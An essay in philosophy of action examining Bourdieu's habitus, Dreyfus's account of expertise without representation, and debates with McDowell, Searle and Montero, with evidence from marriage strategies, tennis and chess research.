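Bourdieu objects that mechanism would need an endless stock of ready-made responses, one for every possible combination of stimuli. He makes fun of an anthropologist who watched his wife in the kitchen for twenty minutes and recorded 480 elementary units of behaviour. His main example of finalism is the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, who held that people decide their suffering is unbearable when they become able to conceive of better conditions, and denied that harsh conditions lead them to do so. Bourdieu objects that this makes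 every action an unprecedented confrontation between a person and the world, as if nobody had any lasting dispositions.

Bourdieu thinks finalist and mechanist descriptions both fail, even for an exchange of gifts. A gives B a present, B gives something in return, and A responds with a larger present. A finalist would say that A gave the first present in order to draw out a return that he could then outdo, while a mechanist would treat the three gifts as steps in a programme. According to Bourdieu, A and B share a habitus, so A's present already suits the return that anyone like B would make, *as if* A had foreseen it.

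The timing of gifts works in a similar way. If a guest returned a gift of equal value within the hour, it would look like settling a bill. Dewerpe (1996), in *La « stratégie » chez Pierre Bourdieu*, quotes Bourdieu's remark that everything happens as if people used the interval between gift and return to hide the truth of the exchange from others and from themselves. Dewerpe also quotes him admitting some hesitation about using the word "strategy". The word can lead readers to forget the "as if" and mistake the sociologist's model for what moves people.

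However, finalism as Bourdieu describes it is an extreme view. Bratman's planner decides on an attack and leaves the details for later. She doesn't act with full understanding or calculate every chance, and she isn't a machine either, so an argument against Sartre doesn't count against her.

### Protention and project

Bourdieu (1998) argues in *Practical Reason* that people can prepare for the future without having it in mind as a goal, contrary to what the finalist assumes. He uses a distinction between *project* and *protention* from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. Noble and Watkins (2003) quote the passage in *So, How Did Bourdieu Learn to Play Tennis?* In a project, a person posits a future as something that may or may not come about. Protention is the sense of what is about to come that belongs to present perception, as when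 someone listening to a familiar tune already hears where it is going.

Bourdieu's favourite illustration is a ball player. In *Familia y parentesco. De la regla a las estrategias*, a 1985 interview with the French anthropologist Pierre Lamaison, he says that a good player is naturally at the spot where the ball will come down, as if the ball controlled him, although he controls the ball. The player starts running as soon as he sees a high ball, and where it will land is part of how it looks to him. Bourdieu calls this the *feel for the game*. It comes from long experience of a particular game, some people have more of it than others, and it can fail.

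People tend to notice such anticipations only when they turn out wrong. Mead mentions two of Bourdieu's examples, a tennis player who misses a shot and a passenger whose lift stops at the first floor on its way down because somebody has called it. The passenger's slight surprise shows that she expected the ride to continue, though she had made no prediction about it.

These examples are good evidence that people can anticipate something without positing it as a goal. They do not show that anticipation replaces plans, since the passenger may well be on her way to catch a train, and the tennis player may have decided before the match to attack her opponent's backhand.

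It is also unclear how far ahead protention can reach. Bourdieu's examples concern the next second or two, but Mead quotes a passage in which Bourdieu includes distant moments too, if their meaning ties them to the present. Bourdieu needs this extension for the idea to cover careers and marriages. But if a wedding five years away can be "almost present" to a father, it is hard to say how his protention differs from a project he hasn't put into words.

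### Marrying off the children

Bourdieu studied marriage in Kabylia, a region of Algeria, and in Béarn, the part of south-west France where he grew up. Anthropologists at the time usually explained marriages by rules of kinship. He spoke of strategies instead, because he thought parents cared as much about the outcome as middle-class French parents do about choosing a good school.

According to *The objective limits of objectivism*, a Kabyle family could not treat each child's marriage separately. It wanted to hold the group together through marriages within the lineage, but also to gain allies through marriages outside it. The eldest son usually married first, outside the lineage and as well as possible, while his younger brothers stayed to work the land.

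A father with several sons could pursue both concerns. He might marry one son into a distant family for the alliance and another to a close relative. He might then marry a third to the daughter of a cousin who had only daughters, which put the cousin in his debt. A father who had only daughters was in a much weaker position, but a skilled one could play relatives off against strangers. He could refuse a kinsman without giving offence, or keep him waiting, and so remain free to accept the most prestigious offer.

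In the interview with Lamaison, Bourdieu compares arranging marriages to playing cards. A family's children are the hand it is dealt, and daughters in particular may be bad cards. Explicit rules, such as inheritance laws and prohibitions on marrying certain relatives, determine what each card is worth but not how to play the hand. Kabyles learned how to play it from childhood, by taking part in social life and in children's games. A strategy that worked in Kabylia would have failed in Béarn, where a family had to save its house and land above all.

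Bourdieu argues that families in similar positions, with a similar feel for the game, will keep arranging the same kind of marriage without following a rule. For example, rich heiresses may regularly marry the younger sons of rich families even though no custom requires it. An anthropologist who sees this pattern may mistake it for a rule.

All this is good evidence that the marriages followed strategies, but weaker evidence that nobody intended them. A father who keeps his cousin waiting in the hope of a better offer has at least two possibilities in view and prefers one of them, so he seems to pass Bourdieu's own test for a strategic intention. Bourdieu finds that the whole series of marriages preserves the family's property and standing and, with them, the existing social order, but the father need not intend that result. He is like Anscombe's man at the pump, who knows that he is filling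 the tank but not that he is poisoning anyone.

We cannot determine from the marriage records how much the fathers calculated, just as we could not determine from a list of moves how much the Nim players did.

### When the conditions change

Changing the rules of Nim could distinguish the drilled player from the one who calculates. A change in social conditions might likewise show whether people act from habitus, because Bourdieu expects their dispositions to outlast the conditions they suited. He calls this *hysteresis*, a term from physics for effects that lag behind their causes.

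Suppose a farmer's eldest son in Béarn has seen 100 heirs look for wives and 80 succeed. Then young women start leaving for the cities, and only 4 of the next 20 heirs find a wife. If the son averages everything he has seen, he will put an heir's chances at 84 in 120, or 70%, when they are now 20%. Bourdieu thinks people misjudge such changes even more, because early experiences count for more than later ones. He uses the same idea to explain conflicts between generations. Parents and children grew up in different conditions, so what seems reasonable to one generation may seem scandalous to the other.

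Something like this happened in Béarn. A note to the interview with Lamaison describes how bachelorhood spread, particularly among eldest sons. They had been privileged because they inherited the land, but the women and younger sons moved away, and the heirs now lost out at the village dances. This fits the idea of hysteresis, but an heir could also have understood the change and stayed because the farm was all he had. A planner with outdated information would also keep making moves that no longer work. Better evidence would come from people who know that conditions have changed and still cannot bring themselves to act on that knowledge.

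In *Of Interest and the Relative Autonomy of Symbolic Power* (Bourdieu, 1988), Bourdieu describes the feel for the game as "an intentionality without intention". Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean being directed at something. A ball player's run is directed at the place where the ball will land, even if she has formed no intention about that place. Habitus is, for Bourdieu, only one source of action among others, though probably the most common. Conscious calculation may take over in some circumstances, certainly in crises that upset the fit between people's habitus and their surroundings. He adds that the ability and inclination to calculate depend on economic and social conditions.

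This concession is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. When conditions change, hysteresis implies that people will carry on as before, while the remark about crises implies that they will start to calculate. Bourdieu doesn't say when to expect each response. When a mill closes, half the weavers in a town might look for other work while the other half wait for it to reopen. He could explain both groups afterwards, but he could not have predicted who would do which. Even in ordinary times, according to the *Outline*, a person may also calculate semi-consciously, doing the same work as the habitus in a different way.

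### Causes, functions and the missing mechanism

The social theorist Jon Elster thinks Bourdieu's explanations are incompatible with each other. In a review of *La Distinction*, Bourdieu's book on taste and social class, Elster complains that sociologists often explain an institution by its useful or harmful effects without showing how those effects sustain it. He also calls it incoherent to speak of a goal that is nobody's goal. He is criticizing Michel Foucault there, but says Bourdieu has made a similar argument for years.

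Dewerpe reports a more specific version, from an essay by Elster that appeared in French in 1982, which holds that preferences cannot be both a product of necessity and explained by their function. For example, a girl from a poor district may have no wish to go to university. Bourdieu says that her poor chances have shaped her wishes. If he also explains her wishes by how they serve the social order, by leaving university places to the children of the better off, he has given two explanations where one would be enough.

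Bourdieu replied in 1988 that Elster had attributed two contradictory positions to him, when the purpose of habitus was to make choosing between them unnecessary. He was stating his aim, which doesn't show that habitus achieves it.

Bourdieu could have given a better answer from his own *Outline*, where the results of past actions form the dispositions behind present ones. The drilled Nim player's habits come from his training, and their function is to win. These two explanations are compatible because somebody corrected the moves that lost. A boy in Kabylia might have learned in a similar way, by seeing which refusals gave offence. But no such process connects the girl's wishes to the social order. Her lack of interest may well help to preserve inequality, but that effect explains her lack of interest only if it helps to produce it. Elster's objection therefore succeeds against Bourdieu's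 larger claims about society but largely fails against his account of skill.

Dewerpe himself complains that Bourdieu never explains what sets unconscious strategies in motion, or where they end and conscious ones begin. Do I know that I am a strategist? Do I know which strategy I have adopted, and does it match what I take my interests to be? He gives the example of a factory owner who reads Charles Babbage on the advantages of dividing labour, is convinced, and mechanises his factory. Is the owner carrying out a strategy that he has formulated? The answer matters a great deal to a historian of the industrial revolution, and habitus alone doesn't provide it.

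Dewerpe also points out that two players with the same cards, in the same state of the game, may play differently, and one of them may invent something new. Bourdieu can say that their histories must have differed, but unless he can say how, that explanation is too easy. Dewerpe calls the fit between people's strategies and the rules of the game a kind of social magic, which the theory depends on but never justifies. He suspects that the system is too coherent for any evidence to refute.

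He nevertheless wants to keep the concept. Historians have learned from it to ask what resources people had, what the rules of the game were and how the game came out, and he finds these questions most fruitful for individuals and small groups such as families. That is a fair assessment of its use in research. But his objection is serious for the narrower question of whether skill requires plans, because attributing a move to the habitus explains little until somebody can describe what the player has learned and how it guides the next move.

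### Learning to play tennis

Bourdieu was a keen tennis player and the son of a postman in a remote village, and Noble and Watkins ask how he could have learned the game if his theory were right. In Bourdieu's account, people acquire a habitus through a kind of unconscious mimicry, unlike imitation, which takes a deliberate effort to copy a model. But sports coaching involves a lot of deliberate effort. In a video on the forehand, the former Australian champion Tony Roche explains the grip, the stance and the movement of the racket, plays the stroke in silence, then plays it again while describing each part. Noble and Watkins also cite the athlete Jane Flemming, who says that people need a plan to succeed in sport.

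They distinguish three levels of awareness. Players reflect on what they have done and might do. They also attend to their bodies, checking a detail of technique or the general feel of a stroke. Finally, they have the practical sense Bourdieu describes, in which the stroke happens without deliberate thought. A player can use all three levels in a single match, and may rely on her trained forehand while she reconsiders her tactics.

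This is a convincing criticism of how Bourdieu thinks people acquire skills, at least for skills that somebody teaches. It has less force against his account of how people use them. A girl who practises her forehand every morning for a year is following a plan to develop a good one. Once the training has given her that disposition, she can return a ball without a plan.

Players do plan tactics in advance and change them during a match. Noble and Watkins note that Bourdieu gives conscious deliberation a role in times of crisis but not in routine adjustments. Yet a player who loses two games and decides to serve wide instead of down the middle is making a routine adjustment. She sees serving wide as one option among several, so by Bourdieu's test she has a strategic intention. Bourdieu conceded that gymnasts never improvise without some presence of mind, but he did not work out what this meant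 for the rest of his theory.

Mead thinks that critics create their own difficulties by treating habitus as a programme that runs without thought. He admits that Bourdieu sometimes encouraged this reading. Dewerpe, for example, cites a passage where Bourdieu likens habitus to computer programs assembled by history. But in the early work, Mead finds "non-consciousness" used as a principle for sociologists rather than a fact about people's minds. The principle is that what people do has a meaning beyond what they intend.

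One of Bourdieu's examples is a novelist who knows that he is writing a novel but not that his choices put into practice a theory of what a novel is. An ironic novelist who parodies that theory knows more, but she may still not know what social conditions drew her to irony. On this reading, people can deliberate, make an effort and understand what they are doing, and still act from habitus. Mead also objects to the picture of people who follow a routine until a sudden shock makes them think about it. When university degrees lose their value because more people hold them, the change takes years, so graduates have time to deny it, make up for it or fight it.

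Mead's reading rebuts the charge that Bourdieu turns people into automata, but it also makes the original sentence much less surprising. If "without strategic intention" means only that a person's conduct belongs to a larger pattern that she does not know about, then even a novelist who outlined every chapter in advance or a chess player who calculated ten moves ahead could act without strategic intention. That claim is probably true, but it is compatible with the view that skill requires plans. Bourdieu challenges that view only if he means what he seems to mean in the passages about ball players, that anticipation itself takes the place of a plan. Whether it can depends on how skilled people produce their moves, which the sociology of marriage cannot establish.

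### Intention without a prior plan

Some management theorists want to accept Bourdieu's account of skill and still say that strategists have intentions. Chia and Holt (2023), in *Strategy, Intentionality and Success*, worry that if strategies simply emerge, as Mintzberg held many do, strategy will look like passive adaptation. To avoid this, they redefine an intention as the spur or urge to act, and distinguish four "logics" by where that urge comes from.

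In the *means–ends logic* of most business schools, strategy comes from a person who sets a goal, compares the options and carries out the best one. The *logic of practices* is largely Bourdieu's, with additions from the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. In this logic, people sense that something is out of place and adjust until it fits, without knowing beforehand what a good fit will be like. As an example, Chia and Holt cite research that traces IKEA's strategy to the egalitarian and resourceful peasant culture of Småland, the Swedish region the company comes from.

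In the *logic of situation*, the urge comes from the circumstances. In a story by the Chinese philosopher Chuang Tzu, Cook Ting carves oxen by letting his knife follow the spaces between the joints, and after nineteen years the blade is still as good as new. A strategist who works like this waits until events are already moving in a useful direction. Chia and Holt take the *logic of potential* from Nietzsche's will to power. It describes an organisation that keeps trying to become something other than it is. The question is what it can do here rather than what it should do.

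This scheme is a useful reminder that people can act with purpose without a prior plan. But it changes the meaning of "intention". Someone who shifts in her chair until she is comfortable has an urge and reduces a tension, but few people would say that she has a strategy. If every such urge is an intention, we need a new word for what distinguishes the strategist who is set on entering the Chinese market from the one who drifts into it. Cook Ting's case doesn't require the new meaning, because he intends to carve the ox in the ordinary sense and leaves the path of the knife to his skill.

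The logic of potential is more closely connected to Bourdieu than Chia and Holt suggest. They say that people who act this way examine how they have been coping and consider the contrary. To do that, people must see their habitual way of acting as one among others, which is what Bourdieu said a genuine strategic intention would require.

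## Whether skilled action is free of thought

Bourdieu never explained how a trained body arrives at its next move, but the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus tried to. Bech (2021), in *Merleau-Ponty's Many-Layered Presence in Bourdieu's Thought*, traces Bourdieu's idea of habitus to the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that a living body deals with its surroundings before it forms any judgement about them. Dreyfus built his theory of expertise on the same view. He thought that experts at their best neither deliberate nor watch themselves, and that nothing in their minds or brains represents the goal they are about to reach. If he is right, a player needs plans while she is learning and can drop them once she is good.

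### From rules to intuition

Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, describes five stages an adult goes through when learning a skill through instruction. The novice chess player learns what each piece is worth and the rule of exchanging pieces whenever she captures more value than she loses. She plays slowly because she has so many rules to remember. The advanced beginner has seen enough positions to recognise features that nobody can define exactly, such as a weakened king's side, and follows maxims about them.

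At the third stage, competence, the player notices more than she can handle, and she copes by choosing a plan. If she decides to attack the king, she can ignore the weaknesses the attack will leave in her own position. No teacher can list which plan suits which position, so she must take responsibility for the choice, and her mistakes start to upset her. Dreyfus thinks she will improve only if they do. Successes and failures that matter to her strengthen some responses and weaken others, until the strengthened responses replace the rules.

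The proficient player, whom Dreyfus equates with a master, sees at once that she should attack but still has to calculate how. The expert, an international master or grandmaster, also sees how to attack, because she has learned to distinguish positions that all call for an attack but need different moves. Dreyfus cites an estimate that a master can tell apart about 50,000 types of position.

On this account, a plan makes up for what a middling player can't yet see. But the last two stages still involve goals. Dreyfus himself writes that the expert "sees how to achieve his goal", so the expert still has one, even if she no longer has to choose it from a list of candidates.

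*Battle of Myths* (2019) relays Dreyfus's 2005 reply to the suggestion that experts still follow the rules they learned, only faster and unconsciously. He compares the rules to training wheels. Once a child has learned to ride a bicycle, nobody supposes that the training wheels are still there but invisible. The comparison shows that people can discard the aids they learned with. It doesn't show that experts have discarded all of them, and a grandmaster can still say what a rook is worth.

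Dreyfus uses simulated neural networks as a model of what replaces the rules. A trainer pairs inputs with the right outputs, and each pairing adjusts the strength of the connections between the simulated neurons. Past inputs then shape how the network responds to new ones, although it stores no memory of any particular case. The drilled Nim player might be similar, since he need not remember the game in which he learned to reach for the pile of 3.

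### Relieving a tension

Learning from mistakes seems to require a goal, since a player has to compare what happened with what she wanted. Dreyfus answered this difficulty with Merleau-Ponty's idea of a *maximal grip*. For example, a visitor to a gallery steps back from a large painting and moves closer to a small one until she can see it well. She has no particular distance in mind, but she feels a slight tension when she stands in the wrong place, and moving relieves it.

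Dreyfus thinks an expert's tennis stroke works the same way. A beginner tries to watch the ball and keep her racket perpendicular to the court. When an expert is absorbed in a match, her arm seems to rise by itself, and she may not be aware of the angle the racket takes. She senses only whether she is getting closer to what feels right. Merleau-Ponty calls this bodily way of being directed at things *motor intentionality*. It differs from a reflex, because the player can stop if she wants to, and from being pushed, because her stroke is a response that can succeed or fail.

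In *Coping with Intentionality*, Rouse argues that skilled coping succeeds by continually adjusting to what the circumstances allow, without a fixed end state that the agent must project beforehand. People can think about a basketball that isn't there, but they can't dribble it. Someone who reaches for a missing light switch gropes at the wall, and her action briefly loses coherence. By contrast, a team can plan for weeks for a match that never takes place.

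Merleau-Ponty compares skilled action to the formation of a soap bubble. Each part of the deformed film responds to local forces until the film becomes a sphere, but the spherical shape plays no role in causing this. Dreyfus admits that skilled action without a represented goal still looks like magic. In the children's game of "hot" and "cold", the searcher doesn't need to know where the object is, but the player giving the clues does. It is unclear who or what gives such clues to a tennis player.

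He finds an answer in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on how the brain produces behaviour in animals such as rabbits. Experience changes the connections in a rabbit's brain, so that a familiar situation puts the brain into what Freeman describes as an energy landscape with peaks and valleys. The rabbit then moves in ways that bring its brain activity down towards the nearest valley.

For example, suppose the best angle for the racket is 20 degrees, and the tension at angle *x* is (*x* − 20)². The slope of the tension is then 2(*x* − 20). Suppose also that at each step the arm turns the racket against the slope by a quarter of its size. At 0 degrees the slope is −40, so the racket turns by 10 degrees. At 10 degrees the slope is −20, so it turns by another 5, and it continues to 17.5 and beyond, halving the remaining distance each time. Each step depends only on the slope at the current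 angle, and no step involves looking up the number 20. But the tension is lowest at 20 degrees because practice rewarded that angle, which leaves open whether the goal is represented. Dreyfus concedes that one could call Freeman's valleys representations, though only "in the very weak sense" that they incorporate past experience and lead to action based on it.

### Three claims in one argument

Dreyfus argues, roughly, that representations of goals play no part in expert action at its best. His reasons are that experts report not deliberating, that they often act too fast to deliberate, and that they perform worse when they think about what they are doing.

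This combines three claims, some of which can be true while others are false. The first is about *deliberation*, which is weighing options or working out what to do. The second is about *awareness* of what one is doing. The third, which is the conclusion, is about *representation*, meaning that something in the player stands for the goal and guides her towards it. A woman driving home may take every turn without deliberating and remember none of them afterwards, while something in her keeps track of where home is. A chess player who spots a checkmate instantly has not deliberated, but she is fully aware of the move and what it will achieve.

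The observations about experts all concern deliberation or awareness, so even if they were all true, the conclusion about representation would need a further argument.

### Whether experts stop deliberating

Dreyfus (2007), in *Response to McDowell*, recalls hearing a grandmaster say that, under extreme time pressure, he sometimes finds his arm making a move before he can take in the position. This is little evidence of how the same man chooses a move when he has twenty minutes.

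Other experts report thinking while they perform. One is Barbara Montero, a philosopher who has danced ballet. According to a review of *Mind, Reason, and Being in the World*, a collection edited by Joseph Schear, her contribution describes deliberating about how to respond to the music and whispering "stretch-lift-whoosh" to keep herself focused. She finds that dancing on autopilot bores the dancer and makes the performance dull. Even the best dancers make mistakes and want to improve, which gives them a reason to keep thinking.

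Montero's evidence comes mainly from her own experience and conversations with other dancers. Ballet also has no opponent, and the choreography is usually set in advance, so a dancer may have attention to spare that a goalkeeper does not. Still, her reports are as good as the ones Dreyfus relies on, and they are enough to refute the general claim that experts don't deliberate. The review also cites research in which highly experienced pilots analysed more than less experienced ones, which helped them understand problems and respond quickly.

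The argument from speed has a similar weakness. Dreyfus says that excellent chess players can play at five to ten seconds a move without serious loss of quality, and that they must then depend "almost entirely" on intuition, which still leaves room for some conscious thought. Montero argues in *Chess and the conscious mind* that players deliberate consciously even when each has one minute for the whole game, relying partly on two small studies of her own. Forty moves in a minute average 1.5 seconds each, but a player who makes thirty of them in one second each has three seconds for each of the other ten, which may be enough to compare two candidate moves.

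We also can't tell from a player's speed whether they are following a plan they made earlier. Bratman's planner, who decided on move 12 to attack the king, can play the next five moves instantly and still be carrying out that decision.

Hubert's brother Stuart Dreyfus, who developed the stages with him, granted in 1982 that chess players calculate future positions. He thought chess was unusual in this respect because a chess position is complete and objective, so an imagined one can mean as much to a player as the one on the board. This is a reasonable defense of the theory for nursing and driving, but it makes chess a poor example of the theory.

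Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who lost the ability to make routine throws to first base, is a famous example used to illustrate the claim that thinking spoils performance. Dreyfus thought Knoblauch had started thinking about his throwing, but Montero points out that Knoblauch never said so. The philosopher John McDowell, Dreyfus's main opponent in the later debate, gave a narrower explanation. He argued that a fielder's arm movements are normally parts of a single action, throwing to first base, and that the throw goes wrong if the fielder tries to perform each movement as a separate action.

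Dreyfus found this convincing, but he still insisted that ordinary monitoring, even noticing that things are going well, is enough to break the flow and worsen play. *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007) claims that people who monitor themselves while acting will be no better than competent, though monitoring is invaluable for learning a skill or solving a problem. McDowell's explanation doesn't support this wider claim. Thinking about one's elbow mid-throw may well be disastrous, but it doesn't follow that a fielder would throw worse for thinking about which base the runner is heading for. Experiments are needed to find out whether the harm depends on what players attend to, and psychologists have done many with ball players.

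### Whether experts know what they are doing

Someone who has stopped deliberating may still know what she is doing, but Dreyfus denied that she must. He liked to quote a passage in which Sartre says that when he runs after a streetcar, there is no "I" in his experience, only the streetcar to be caught. Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, report that Dreyfus also loved to cite the basketball player Larry Bird, who said that he often didn't realise he had passed the ball until a moment or so later.

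Bird's remark is good evidence against the view that people always know, without observing themselves, what they are doing intentionally. However, the remark is about a single pass, and Bird presumably knew throughout that he was playing basketball and which team he was playing for.

The Sartre passage supports Dreyfus less than he thought. Dan Zahavi, a phenomenologist, finds in both Sartre and Martin Heidegger the view that unreflective experience includes an implicit awareness of oneself. In *Mindedness, mindlessness and first person authority* he disputes Dreyfus's claim that the idea of "mindless" coping comes from distinguished predecessors. Dreyfus conceded in a note that Heidegger might disagree with him. He preferred to follow Merleau-Ponty and models of the brain in which consciousness becomes involved only after the brain has detected that something is going wrong.

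McDowell disagreed with Dreyfus about concepts. He held that a person can think about whatever she experiences. She may have no name for a shade of colour, but she can remember it and judge that the curtains match it. He argued that a player absorbed in a game likewise uses her conceptual abilities, and is aware that she is the one acting, even though she is not deliberating. A master playing very fast chess can say afterwards why he made a move.

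Dreyfus misread McDowell twice, as he later acknowledged, before he located their disagreement. He first took McDowell to mean that skilled people apply general concepts, and then that their minds stand back from what their bodies do. Cheng, in *Self, Action, and Passivity*, describes how Dreyfus at first contrasted detached rule-following with coping with a particular situation, and later replaced this with a contrast between being a subject and being absorbed. By then the two philosophers had much in common. As *McDowell and Dreyfus on unreflective action* (2010) observes, both thought that skill is embodied and that skilled people discern what a particular situation calls for.

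Dreyfus still objected to the phrase "at work". He argued that people exercise a capacity on some occasions and not on others. A carpenter *can* notice that a hammer is too heavy for the job, but it doesn't follow that this ability is operating whenever he hammers. This is a fair point, but Dreyfus and McDowell may have meant different things by the phrase. A lifeguard who sits in her chair all afternoon is on duty, although she rescues nobody. McDowell seems to think that a player's conceptual abilities are at work in this sense, while Dreyfus means that the player is actively using them. Dreyfus did accept that an absorbed player must be able to start monitoring herself when something goes wrong.

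The reviewer of *Mind, Reason, and Being in the World* thinks McDowell settled for too simple an explanation of skilled action. Knoblauch, in his good years, could have said that he was throwing to first base to get the runner out, but that doesn't explain why he released the ball just then and at that speed. A more detailed explanation might be something he made up afterwards. Experts can also be wrong about what they do. Experiments have shown that cricket batsmen don't keep their eye on the ball, though many are convinced that they do.

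This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks experts understand the details of their own skill. But the fielder's banal answer, "To get the runner out," is important for the question of intentions. It refers to a future state, and he would give it without hesitation, so he has an aim and knows what it is. His answer doesn't show whether he also has a plan for achieving that aim, or knows how his arm achieves it.

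### What counts as representing a goal

The examples of Montero's dancers and McDowell's chess master don't settle whether a player who neither deliberates nor notices what she is doing might still represent a goal. Searle thought she must, since on his theory, as Gehrman and Schwenkler describe it, a person acts intentionally only if she has a mental state that represents her goal and causes her body to move.

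Dreyfus replies that skilled people experience the reverse. The situation seems to draw the movement out of the tennis player, and she doesn't feel an intention causing her arm to move. He agrees with Searle that her action must have conditions under which it counts as successful, but denies that she must have them in mind.

Searle (2005), in *The Phenomenological Illusion*, answers that Dreyfus has confused how an action feels with how it is structured. Walking to the door without thinking feels different from walking there with full concentration, but either action succeeds only if the person's intention brings about the movement. Similarly, a racket feels like part of a good player's arm, though it has no nerve endings. Searle also insists that he has always used "representation" to mean anything that sets conditions for success, not a picture or a sentence in the head. So if a stroke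 can go better or worse, he argues, the player represents what would make it better.

Searle is right in this sense of the word, but that does little against Dreyfus, who never denied that strokes can go well or badly. If that is all it takes to represent a goal, then the drilled Nim player represents his too, and we still don't know whether anything in him stands for an empty table and guides his moves.

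Searle's position is also inconsistent, as Kelly (2005) points out in *Closing the Gap*. Searle ties the content of a mental state to what its owner could in principle become conscious of, but he also says that logical analysis reveals content which experience doesn't. Kelly discusses perception, and his solution is to separate what a person's experience presents to her from the conditions that make it a case of seeing at all. A similar distinction would help with tennis. A good return may require the racket to meet the ball at 20 degrees, without this angle being part of what the player intends.

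Searle had a better reply, that people can form intentions at the level of the whole action. An intention to serve, or to win the point, can govern everything the player does, without separate intentions for the details. For those, a practised player relies on what Searle called the *Background*, which *Dreyfus Searle Debate* (2019) explains as a set of capacities that are not themselves representations but make representation possible. Dreyfus could accept much of this, and in his response to McDowell he nearly does. He writes that a basic action such as eating dinner or going for a walk always has an "I" that plans and initiates the action as a whole, while the activity that contributes to it goes on without one.

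This is a large concession, because it allows a tennis player to have a plan for the match and an intention to win it, and confines Dreyfus's claim to the strokes. It is less clear what he should say about chess, where a move could count either as an action the player initiates or as a contribution to the larger action of playing the game.

Even for the strokes, Dreyfus's argument may show less than he thought. Webber (2002) argues in *Doing Without Representation* that Dreyfus's examples rule out only representations made up of concepts. The paper discusses people in a lift, who shuffle until they stand a customary distance apart, without planning to or knowing what the distance is. They have no thought such as "sixty centimetres", but their brains might still register both the actual gap and a comfortable one. *Representation and deliberate action* notes that what a representation is, and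 how we should think of it, depends on the level at which a theory places it. Dreyfus's evidence from experience bears most directly on conscious representations.

The fact that thinking can disrupt a skilled performance does not support the claim that skilled action is free of thought. Someone reciting a memorised telephone number may lose her place if asked which digit follows the seven, even though she has stored the number.

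A test that doesn't depend on how the player feels would help. A coach could put a coin on the court, ask an expert to serve at it, and then move it. If she can adjust at once to places she has never practised, the coin's position seems to enter into her action as something that can vary while the rest of her serve stays the same. The position would then be represented in a stronger sense than the one in which a valley in Freeman's landscape represents a goal. Dreyfus could reply that aiming at a coin is deliberate and therefore not absorbed coping, but then much of what happens in a real match would not be absorbed coping either.

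### Knowing how and knowing that

A parallel dispute concerns what skilled people know. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts. He reasoned that if people had to consider a proposition before acting intelligently, they would also have to consider it intelligently, which would require considering another proposition first, and so on without end.

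In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied that people can use what they know without considering it, as we do when we open a door by turning the handle. On their view, which philosophers call *intellectualism*, knowing how is a kind of knowing that. A woman knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows of some way of riding that it is a way for her to ride, and thinks of it in a practical manner. Someone who has never ridden could watch a cyclist and know that the cyclist's way of riding is a way for her to ride, but still not know how to ride.

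Critics object that the theory depends mostly on the phrase "in a practical manner", which is hard to explain without mentioning the ability that the theory was meant to explain. If intellectualism is correct, it contradicts Dreyfus's claim that the content of absorbed skill is not propositional. It is compatible with his claim that experts act without deliberating, since Stanley and Williamson agree that people needn't consider what they know. It also doesn't support the view that skill requires plans. The drilled Nim player may know, of his way of playing, that it is a way to win, but knowing this doesn't commit him to anything, as having a plan would.

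### Dividing the work

Dreyfus accepted that experts think when something goes wrong, and Montero argues that they think much of the time. Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain proposed in 2016 that skilled performers normally control most of the details of an action automatically and use thought to work out what is happening, what matters most and what to do next. A cyclist coming down a wet mountain road balances without thinking about it, but she looks for gravel, remembers that the next bend tightens, and decides to brake early. On this account, she thinks because the descent is demanding, even if nothing has gone wrong.

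This division explains why both sides could find experts who agreed with them. A dancer who is thinking about the music rather than her ankles can truthfully say either that she was thinking or that her body did it by itself. The division also fits an example that Gehrman and Schwenkler offer in support of Dreyfus, in which a philosopher lecturing on a familiar topic chooses her words, makes eye contact and responds to the mood of the class without attending to how she does it. But they add that background objectives structure and explain what she does. She knows, for instance, that she has to reach the second objection before the hour is up. Gehrman and Schwenkler read Dreyfus as offering an account at least as plausible as the usual one rather than refuting it. On that reading, he can accept that she follows a lesson plan.

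The division also limits where motor intentionality applies. Chia and Holt apply the idea to business strategy, and object that even theorists who say goals emerge during action still assume that somebody has represented those goals. That assumption is often correct. Someone opening a door can adjust their grip to the doorknob without representing it as a doorknob, but a board that votes to enter the Chinese market has represented that market, even if its members rely heavily on their feel for the business.

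In tennis, it is fairly easy to tell which part of playing is detail, because hitting the ball is itself difficult. In chess, anyone can move a piece, and nearly all the skill lies in choosing the move. If thought deals with the situation, a strong chess player should choose worse moves when something prevents her from thinking, whereas Dreyfus would expect her to choose almost as well.

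## How far ahead chess players look

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed strong chess players positions and asked them to think aloud as they chose a move. According to Fernand Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, the world-class players did not consider many more moves than the weaker experts, but they turned to the promising ones much sooner. In de Groot's view, world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

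That sounds like Dreyfus's expert, who sees what to do without working it out. But players can report only the thoughts they notice and have time to put into words, and a master who rejects three moves in a second may mention none of them. De Groot's players also calculated after their first impression, and Gobet points out that most of de Groot's 460-page book is about how they did this.

### Memory for positions

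In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon tested how much of a chess position players can take in at a glance. They showed a position to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds, then asked each to rebuild it on an empty board. When the position came from a real game and had about 24 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the others. His memory was exceptional only for the kinds of position that come up in chess. The study tested only three people, but other researchers have since found the same advantage for real positions in much larger groups.

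Chase and Simon proposed that experts store *chunks*, familiar groups of pieces. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* puts a typical chunk at three or four pieces. It also describes a later version of the theory, which adds *templates*, larger structures with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. Players link both chunks and templates to typical moves, so a player who recognises a pattern also thinks of a move.

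This theory combines recognition with look-ahead. Gobet stresses that a player who imagines a future position can recognise patterns in it too, and these suggest the next move to imagine. Stored patterns therefore make deep search easier, but also less necessary, because a player who recognises a position as bad can stop there. Gobet built both effects into a computer model called SEARCH, and in his simulations the average depth of search still rose with skill. With 150,000 chunks, roughly a grandmaster's store, the model got 62% of the moves it considered from templates, 23% from chunks and 15% from general rules of thumb. Nobody has counted the sources of a human grandmaster's ideas in this way.

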